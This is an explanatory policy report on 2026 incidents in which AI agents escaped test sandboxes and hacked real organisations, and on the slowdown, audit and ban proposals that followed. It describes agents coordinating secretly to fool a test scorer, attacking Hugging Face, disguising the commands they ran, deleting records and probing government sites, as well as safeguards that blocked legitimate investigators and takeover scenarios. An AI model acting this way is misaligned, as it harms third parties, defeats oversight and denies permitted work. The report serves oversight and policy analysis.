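# Proposals to slow frontier AI development or test it independently after the AI hacking incidents of 2026

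## The hacking incidents that prompted the proposals

In 2026, AI models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into the computer systems of real organisations that no one had told them to attack. In most cases, the developer or a testing firm working with it was measuring how well the model could hack, and the model reached the open internet when the testers believed it could not. OpenAI disclosed the largest case on 21 July. Heads of AI companies, some of their employees, legislators and campaigners responded by proposing to slow AI development, pause it, or have independent bodies test the models and inspect the companies. How much difference any of these measures would have made depends on what went wrong in each case.

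### Terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Its developer may sell it or keep it in-house. A closed model is one that users can reach only through the developer's service, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, so the developer can monitor what they do, restrict them or withdraw the model. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers set during training, anyone can download. People can then run the model on their own machines and alter it. Nobody can recall the model once it has been downloaded.

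An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by running commands, using software and connecting to other systems. One model can run as thousands of agents at the same time.

Developers safeguard the models they sell with training to refuse harmful requests, filters, monitoring, and rules about who gets access. When they test a model's hacking ability, they turn some of these safeguards off to find out the most it could do. The main remaining barrier is then the sandbox, a closed-off computing environment meant to keep the agent being tested away from outside systems.

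Public debate often conflates two kinds of hacking. In unsanctioned hacking, an AI agent attacks a system that nobody asked it to attack. In misuse hacking, a person uses an AI model to attack a system. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a campaign in which a suspected criminal did this and took thousands of credentials within six hours. The known unsanctioned cases happened mostly inside AI companies or at their testing partners, during training or tests, so slower development or an inspector with access to the test logs would intervene where the problem starts. Misuse starts with a customer or someone who has downloaded a model, possibly an old one, and limiting the training of the next model would not take away the model they already use.

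The victim may not be able to tell which kind of attack it faces. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, first described the July attack, its staff did not know which model was behind it. They thought the attacker had either bypassed a closed model's safeguards or used an open-weight model that had none.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a standard test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each task gives an agent a piece of software to break into, and the agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a piece of data called a "flag". The sandbox let agents install software packages through an internal server but gave them no direct internet access.

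Trouble with that server had begun two months earlier. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI traced it to training runs in May, when an agent that could not find a file left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and wrote their own. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet, and around that time an internal team noticed part of the activity. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that nobody needed to stop it. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked out the server, and OpenAI found that they had gained administrator control of it. Engineers fixed the weakness they had found, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet understand that the agents had been writing to one another.

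The fullest account of the following week is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which three outside researchers wrote after six days on OpenAI's premises. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, intending to keep them isolated from one another, but roughly 1,200 found a way to communicate. By 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face.

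Many of these agents had an impossible task, because ExploitGym's builders had unintentionally included programs that nobody can break into using the specified weakness. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board were among the hardest 22 per cent.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI (2026) had written in its announcement of 21 July that the models had gone after the test's solutions, which was wrong, or at least incomplete. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents could already produce the flag for any task. But they believed that the scorer would check the record of their actions and fail them for not obtaining the flag in the intended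 way. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI had never put such a check in place, and the flags the agents already had would have passed.

The agents' written reasoning shows that they often recognised the attack as outside their assignment. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* quotes one agent: "Task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 1,200 agents, only a handful considered alerting anyone at OpenAI, and none did. The investigators had to leave much of the reading to unreliable AI tools, so the counts are estimates, but the main finding does not depend on exact figures.

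Two models took part. OpenAI's public model GPT-5.6 Sol was running with reduced safeguards, alongside an internal research model of comparable size that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never intended to release. The internal model did most of the hacking, but agents running on Sol also executed code on a Hugging Face server and copied some private data. A rule that applies only when a company releases a model, or only to unreleased models, would therefore not have covered both.

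Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from access to one machine to control across several clusters in under 13 hours.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did, through its own AI-assisted monitoring. Its staff shut the intruder out, rebuilt the affected machines and told the police. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, also reports that the company's investigators first tried to analyse the attack logs with closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The investigators completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own computers.

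OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached its data. Two days later, an alert went off about agents interfering with OpenAI's own infrastructure. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. They compared findings with Hugging Face and realised that both firms were investigating the same event. The public learned of OpenAI's part in it the next day, a week after the attack ended. OpenAI later conceded that some earlier signals could have prompted a faster response.

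Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, and the software it distributes was clean. The agents altered one private code repository, but the change never reached a released product. They also used other people's accounts on four other services, and used two of those services to relay or store material. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data and maintains that the guardrails on its commercial products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. This offers customers some reassurance, but it offers less to anyone worried about what happens inside a developer before release, where those guardrails were not running.

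### Tests that went wrong at Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search its records of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described the first three cases. Anthropic found a fourth in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and a search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe. All four occurred in hacking exercises built by Irregular, an outside security-testing firm. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

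The earliest of the four dates from January 2026, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after trying and failing to abandon its task. The other three date from April or later:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to share a name with the fictional target. It got into a database with several hundred rows of live data, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
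- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to reach more of that company's infrastructure.
- An internal research model broke into one company's application, then worked out that the target was real and stopped.

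In July, Anthropic considered these cases closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had apparently mistaken real systems for simulated ones. But by September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, it had judged the behaviour misaligned, meaning at odds with how a model's developers want it to act. It concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on.

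An experiment on Mythos 5 strongly supported the new view. Researchers restarted the model from various points in the original run and edited what it saw to make it clearer that the setting was real. Mythos 5 was then more likely to state that it might do harm, but it mostly kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated exercise with no legitimate solution, the same model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, against roughly 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the lower figure may be a poor guide to how they would act on a real network. Anthropic found no coordination between agents in the four cases and no attempt to hide anything. It believes that proper isolation would have prevented all of them.

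On 5 August Meta confirmed a similar case, in which its Muse Spark model exploited a weakness in another company's systems after a misconfiguration by Irregular gave the model internet access (Willison, 2026). Meta promised a full retrospective once it had finished investigating (Fortune, 2026).

Google's incident happened earlier but became public later. In May, during another Irregular test, Gemini models got into the systems of three companies. Google learned of this at the end of July but did not think it had to tell the public, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Its reasons were that the models had done no harm and had stopped each intrusion when they found that the company was real. The models also took no information, according to Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*. Google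 confirmed the hacks on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them.

OpenAI has also disclosed that one of its models attacked a real website during an Irregular exercise, so the same testing firm was involved in incidents at all four developers. Much of what went wrong stemmed from that firm's test environments and from developers not checking them, so these were not four entirely separate failures of containment. The Hugging Face attack had a different origin. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported that configuration errors gave Meta's and Anthropic's models a way out, whereas OpenAI's agents escaped by themselves using a previously unknown flaw.

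Another incident occurred during independent testing by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. From 25 to 28 July, the institute deliberately gave agents live internet access and turned off the developers' hacking filters. Agents took unsanctioned action on the internet in 19 instances across 122 attempts. Most of these instances involved Mythos 5, and a few involved GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious one, Mythos 5 tried to persuade the maintainers of a real software project to accept malicious code. The attempt failed, and the institute knew of no harm to anyone.

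### OpenAI's agents on public and government websites

More incidents involving OpenAI's agents became public in September, this time mostly through people outside the company. On 4 September, a group of independent researchers reported that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had posted 18,000 messages on DSEwiki, a public German website, over six weeks. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reported that they used 3,700 distinct names. The agents shared test answers and discussed ways around their restrictions. They kept posting in June while the site's administrator was deleting their pages. OpenAI acknowledged the episode and called it misalignment, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. About a week later, three of the same researchers reported that OpenAI agents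 had attacked RubyGems, a public repository of software packages, in May.

In June, an OpenAI agent got past the restrictions on a government site, a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian authorities heard about it in September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen individual patients' records, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

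On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also gone beyond their instructions on US federal websites over the summer. They had collected government data using developer keys they had found, and reposted public material from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, elsewhere on the internet. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that all of the information was public. Transluce, another AI evaluator, reported a more serious incident, in which agents that appeared to be OpenAI's tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and the department found no sign of any effect on its website or databases.

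By then there had been another escape. On 20 September an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a research question. An alert sounded within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. The consequences appear to have been slight. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI had tightened its security after the Hugging Face attack, but the new measures proved insufficient. The company then suspended training of its most capable models for the second time in three months.

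OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that week that the Hugging Face attack was still the most severe event the company had seen. *Fortune* reported on 25 September that, in a milder case, OpenAI's agents had leaked 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users. In October Anthropic also disclosed activity by its own agents on outside websites. According to the *New York Times*, this included 20 incomplete visa applications on the US State Department's site. The department did not process them.

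### Pace and outside knowledge

In September, OpenAI doubted that the industry had solved its problems well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*). Anthropic cited its own incidents as a reason to pace frontier development so that safety and security research could keep up. The incidents only partly support these concerns about pace. An open network connection is a configuration mistake that a company can make at any speed, and the Claude models in the July report got into systems with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. OpenAI's cases support the concerns more strongly, because its agents escaped sandboxes that the company believed secure, and did so again after it had strengthened them.

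The incidents also raised the question of whether anyone outside the companies would have known about them. Hugging Face caught its intruder but could not identify it until OpenAI came forward. Of the three organisations in Anthropic's July report, the two that the company managed to reach had noticed nothing. Google kept quiet for about seven weeks, and Australia's government learned of a breach of its own portal only after roughly three months. The messages on the German wiki and the attack on RubyGems came to light only through independent researchers, who worked from traces on public websites. In an August letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote, "We cannot wait for a more consequential incident", and called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and a duty to disclose.

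## The case for a coordinated slowdown

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the world to be able to slow AI development if it ever had to. By September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was arguing that it was time to slow down, and in November he outlined a law that would bind every frontier developer. Supporters of a coordinated slowdown want rival companies to slow down together so that AI capabilities improve more slowly, but they do not want development to stop.

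### The staff statement

More than 1,200 people had signed by 29 July, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). The signatories included Amodei, several of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing. They wrote that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time to address emerging risks" (quoted in Reece, 2026). They were most concerned about AI systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control. Experts told Nolan that no company can credibly slow down alone, because less cautious rivals would overtake it. On this view, the missing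 tools are ways to verify that a slowdown is happening and to hold every company to the same rules.

No signer asked any company to slow down at that point, which probably helped employees of fierce rivals agree on a text. They also signed before most of the facts about the July attack were public. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz described in August how the debate changed once people learned that OpenAI had trained models for months while the models had access to what was in effect a shared message board. Many became far more alarmed about both the models and OpenAI's supervision of them.

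### Amodei's September essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued for a slowdown, having previously wanted only the option of one. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI models were increasingly able to help build the next generation of models. He argued that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results if left unchecked.

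His other reason was the Hugging Face attack. It did little damage, but Amodei thought that a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm of agents could have done catastrophic damage. He worried that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also urged every frontier company to act as if the attack had happened to it, since similar but milder incidents had occurred across the industry.

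The forecast covers roughly March to September 2027, so nobody can check it yet. It depends on models becoming more capable without behaving better, and the evidence on behaviour is mixed. Newer Claude models did better than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's simulated exercise, but OpenAI's agents escaped again in September.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the July attack, reached a similar conclusion from the agents' records. Writing in a personal capacity, she called the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last that people will get. She compared it with the cheating researchers had documented six months earlier, when a single agent might edit a test to make it pass. In July, more than a thousand agents worked together on long projects to undermine the scoring. Some accepted failure on their own task to help the group. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators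 studied, an agent ran one command while making it look as if it had run another.

Cotra thinks another jump of that size could lead agents to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company, and that frontier agents will probably be able to do so within about six months. The agents could then weaken the monitoring, draw newer models into the operation and take over more of the company's work. She does not predict that AI will seize power within six months. She says the July agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and took little trouble to hide from people. Future agents might hide better, or a company might cover up the signs, so waiting for a clearer warning could mean waiting too long.

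Much of Cotra's argument is a judgement about motives that agents have not yet shown. The investigators found no case of agents successfully altering logs after the fact, and being determined to pass a test is quite different from being determined to keep control of a company. But the attack shows that OpenAI could miss large-scale cooperation among its agents for weeks, and that is almost enough to support Cotra's case for caution.

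Amodei proposed three steps, which governments and companies need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access, the means to check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. Amodei expected some of this to need government help because of legal obstacles.
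3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Amodei also tried to answer an old objection to slowing down, that nobody knows what to do with the extra time. He found this objection convincing when campaigners called for a pause in 2023. Models then could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks, so studying them would have taught researchers little about the dangers of later systems. Current models can do these things, and he thinks researchers can learn a lot from them about what goes wrong. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The public would also have more time to decide how it wants people to use the technology.

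Other heads of AI companies responded quickly. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reported that Elon Musk, founder of the developer xAI, posted "Dario is right" and that Sam Altman told OpenAI's employees the company was considering slowing development. Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, also reported their support. Their support required little of them, as neither man had yet accepted a limit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

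### How strong is the evidence of acceleration?

When Amodei wrote in September that AI was advancing drastically faster, outsiders had little data to check this claim. In November, Pachocki published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), partly to give the industry a shared measure for pacing AI development.

Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. To measure how well it predicts, researchers give the finished model text it has not seen and record the probability it assigns to each actual next piece. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities, so a lower loss means better prediction.

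Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures covered 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5 in 2022, all tested on the same text from the company's codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the annual fall in perplexity grew from about 2 per cent to about 14 per cent.

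The change is striking, but there are only 13 models in all, so the steep part of the line rests on few points. It could also be explained without AI speeding up its own development. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) pointed out that OpenAI was widely known to have failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research bearing fruit at once. The sudden fall could therefore come from OpenAI fixing its pretraining and then applying a backlog of ordinary human research. gw did not consider this proven, but thought any other explanation should have to be shown to be better.

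Broader measures of capability did not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reported on a METR note of 5 December about the discrepancy. METR hypothesized that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as long written reasoning, and that a test of how well a model predicts the next piece of text does not capture this difference.

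Separate evidence comes from Anthropic, which let METR's researchers review internal data and interview staff. In November they estimated that the company was improving its models' ability on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and they believed that help from AI accounted for much of the gain (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Anthropic had already argued, in research published in June, that Claude wrote the large majority of the new code in its codebase. Google DeepMind also credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, according to Constantin's *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026).

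The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024 and still active when METR's report on Anthropic came out), doubted that AI help was speeding up AI progress. On a public index that combines many benchmarks, OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. The two companies may have gained from the same training method at different times. If AI help had added a second acceleration, the frontier should now be advancing about four times as fast as before 2024, and it is not.

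Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating on its own. Progress had roughly doubled in speed without hitting a shortage of computing power, which counts against the view that such shortages would block any speed-up. Shortages could still limit progress later.

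So Amodei's claim that progress has sped up is well supported, at least for OpenAI and Anthropic. His claim that AI itself is the main cause is plausible but contested, and the runaway process he fears remains a forecast. The right remedy depends on the cause. If OpenAI was catching up on two years of delayed work, the speedup will end by itself, and restricting the use of AI in AI research would do little to slow it. Safety teams would have had less time than they expected, whatever the cause.

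### The November proposal and its speed limits

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, Amodei set out five principles for a US federal law. He still considered a halt infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because the benefits are great, and because he believes that companies can build AI safely. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarised the principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

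- **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess the risks each time they start to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would run mandatory tests, with the power to block releases and internal training.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every company covered by the law would have to admit them.
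- **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
- **Pacing the frontier.** The law would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

States could go further than the federal law in most areas, and companies that complied with it could still be sued for harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with both provisions. He was less convinced by Amodei's underlying belief that careful engineering and moderate caution can make the risks very small, and he thought even Anthropic's own standards were still far too low.

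The most novel part is the speed limit, a waiting period during which a company could not use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to make future frontier models more capable. Amodei suggests perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. The company could presumably keep using its older models for this work, so research would continue, but its newest model would not immediately help build the next one. He means the limit to draw a line on a spectrum of self-improvement. At one end, companies have for years used AI models for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other, a model would build its successor without any human intervention or understanding, and the successor would do the same.

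Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of the wait on its own, as an experiment, with an exception for safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) took the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 as a sign of commercial pressure on the company. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) roughly estimated the total delay from the shorter wait. The estimate assumes that six more generations of models separate the start of full self-improvement from the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it, and that no progress happens during the waits. Six waits of 14 days would then delay that point by 84 days.

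Häggström, who wants Anthropic to stop, used this calculation to argue for dismissing the pledge. The same calculation is more favorable to the proposed law. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540 days, close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September. But the assumption that nothing improves during a wait is generous, since companies would still have their older models, staff and computers.

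OpenAI's Pachocki has suggested a different kind of limit, based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Companies would adopt "common limits", and each would promise not to cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf and published the company's loss curve in return. But he pointed out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems.

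A limit based on pretraining loss alone would miss large differences in capability. Lorica (2026) noted in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Companies that reached a loss limit could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. They could also use the wait to find better training methods, then advance faster once the limit was lifted.

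### Release, training and internal use

Proposals to slow AI down may mean that a company should release a model later, train it later, or restrict what its own staff and agents do with it. By the end of November, Anthropic was doing some of each. It had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests, improve. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described the pause as a way to let safety measures catch up. Anthropic had also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and moved the pretraining of its next generation from November to January at the earliest.

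Delaying releases would have prevented almost none of the summer's unsanctioned hacking. Most of it happened during training or testing, and the main attacker of Hugging Face was a model that OpenAI never meant to release. Nolan reported that US officials had made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers, but GPT-5.6 Sol still took part in the attack from inside the company. In September, OpenAI delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen safeguards, and about two weeks later an internal research model escaped from a training environment.

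Delaying a model's release mainly addresses misuse hacking, by keeping the model away from criminals among the company's customers and giving the company time to improve its filters. That is a reasonable aim, but a delay does not reduce the risk of unsanctioned hacking if the company keeps testing and using the model internally.

Slower training would have affected the problem at OpenAI at a much earlier stage. Agents began leaving one another notes during training runs in May, and the September escape also came from a training environment. If the company had stopped the affected work at any of the warning signs it had before the attack, and waited until it understood them, the test run of 8 July would not have started when it did. A longer schedule alone might have changed nothing, because staff investigated an alert in June and let the run continue.

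The proposed speed limit on self-improvement would probably not have prevented the attack either. It would bar a company from using a new model to improve later ones, but Anthropic's version would still allow its use for safety and security work. Measuring how well a model can hack most naturally counts as such work. Other parts of Amodei's plan are more relevant to the attack. A risk assessment before internal use might have covered what would happen if the sandbox failed, and an outside tester with the power to block training could have acted on the signs in May and June.

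The tests at Anthropic, Meta and Google went wrong mainly because Irregular's test environments were connected to the internet by mistake. Fewer new models would mean fewer tests and fewer chances for this mistake, but checking the connection would have been much easier. These incidents support slowing down only if companies use the time to fix this kind of problem. Some evidence suggests they would. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and The Straits Times reported that Amodei thought the training delay had helped. It is much less clear whether six weeks is long enough to make real progress on alignment.

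### The 2023 plan for coordinated pausing

Researchers had worked out a scheme of this kind three years earlier. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed that all frontier developers stop certain work whenever one of them finds a sufficiently dangerous capability. The two authors, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, laid out five steps:

1. Developers or outside organisations test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
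2. When a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses further training of that model and work on similar ones.
3. Other developers learn of the result and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safety precautions.
5. Developers resume only when they have met set safety thresholds.

Besides pausing training, developers would hold back deployment, restrict access to similar models that customers already use, and stop publishing related research. Developers cannot restrict access to open-weight models after release, so Alaga and Schuett wanted participants to keep their frontier models closed. They described four ways to run the scheme: voluntary pauses under public pressure, an agreement among developers, a single auditor that tests several companies' models, or a legal duty to pause. They considered antitrust law a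 serious obstacle to agreements between competitors.

Under the 2023 plan, a developer would continue at full speed until a model failed a test, and would then stop the relevant work altogether. Amodei's waiting period, by contrast, would apply to every significantly more capable model, including one that had passed all its tests. His threshold principle is closer to the 2023 plan because it would also block particular models until safety measures caught up.

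In 2023, Alaga and Schuett knew of no established evaluation for the ability to exploit software vulnerabilities, apart from the work of a team that OpenAI had commissioned before releasing GPT-4. By 2026, developers routinely ran such tests with tens of thousands of agents at a time. The 2023 plan calls for isolating a model once it has shown a dangerous capability. In the summer's incidents, models attacked real systems during the tests that were supposed to reveal that capability, so developers would have to isolate models before testing them.

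AI models also now do part of the research. In 2023 the authors could still treat "related research" as something people do and publish, and they were unsure whether developers should stop that too. Anyone designing a pause today would also have to decide which work AI models may continue, a question Amodei's waiting period is meant to answer.

The hardest part of the plan, deciding how dangerous a model must be to trigger a pause, is still unresolved. Alaga and Schuett wanted a threshold high enough to make pauses rare but low enough to catch every dangerous model, and they left it to others to set it. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were still discussing which measurements a common limit should use.

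## The case for a legal halt or emergency shutdown powers

Some legislators and campaigners want governments to have the power to stop the most advanced AI, rather than wait for AI companies to agree on a common limit. Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable. One bill in the US Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would forbid companies to build certain systems. Another, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the government order a company to slow or shut down a system after a serious incident. A campaign called Team Human wants countries to agree on a global slowdown.

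### The 2023 pause letter

Calls for a halt predate the hacking incidents. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter said governments should "step in and institute a moratorium" if the labs refused. More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed it, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

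No leading lab paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. Musk announced xAI a few months later. In December 2025 he said he would "certainly slow down AI and robotics" if he could. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too. Amodei said in February that he favoured trying to slow down if other countries did the same. Each described a problem his own company could not solve alone, and the letter gave governments a role for much the same reason.

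The Future of Life Institute later dropped the six-month term and called for a prohibition on superintelligence, usually understood as AI that surpasses human reasoning. It published the new call, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, with a US poll in which 64 per cent of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Unlike a six-month pause, which ends on schedule even if AI is no safer, a conditional ban lasts until its condition is met. Someone would still have to decide when scientists have agreed.

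### Why companies might not stop themselves

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas begin their case for the superintelligence ban by pointing out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all promised to stop or pause if their models outpaced their safeguards. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published on 3 September, said that none of them had taken meaningful steps to back up this promise. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training for a while that autumn, but companies choose when to stop and when to start again, under the same competitive pressure that worries Amodei.

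The case for a halt also rests on the risk that a failure could be irreversible. Sanders fears a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported. Some employees of AI companies fear worse. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer who endorsed the bill in a personal capacity, considers an existential catastrophe the most likely result of the current path, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

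Nothing that happened in 2026 came close to this. The claim is a forecast about more capable systems, and people who think it very improbable have little reason to accept a permanent ban. But if a catastrophe would do permanent damage, even a modest chance of it could justify stopping, and by the time anyone had proof it could be too late.

If companies will not reliably stop themselves, and a late stop might be useless, a public authority needs the power to stop them. Casar told reporters that relying on voluntary commitments and letting each company set its own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". His comparison is fair, but a legal power helps only if the government is willing to use it. In September President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and he described AI as a race that the United States was winning.

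### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill that Sanders and Casar unveiled on 23 September combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. The ban would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence, which the bill's official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines in two ways. A system qualifies if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

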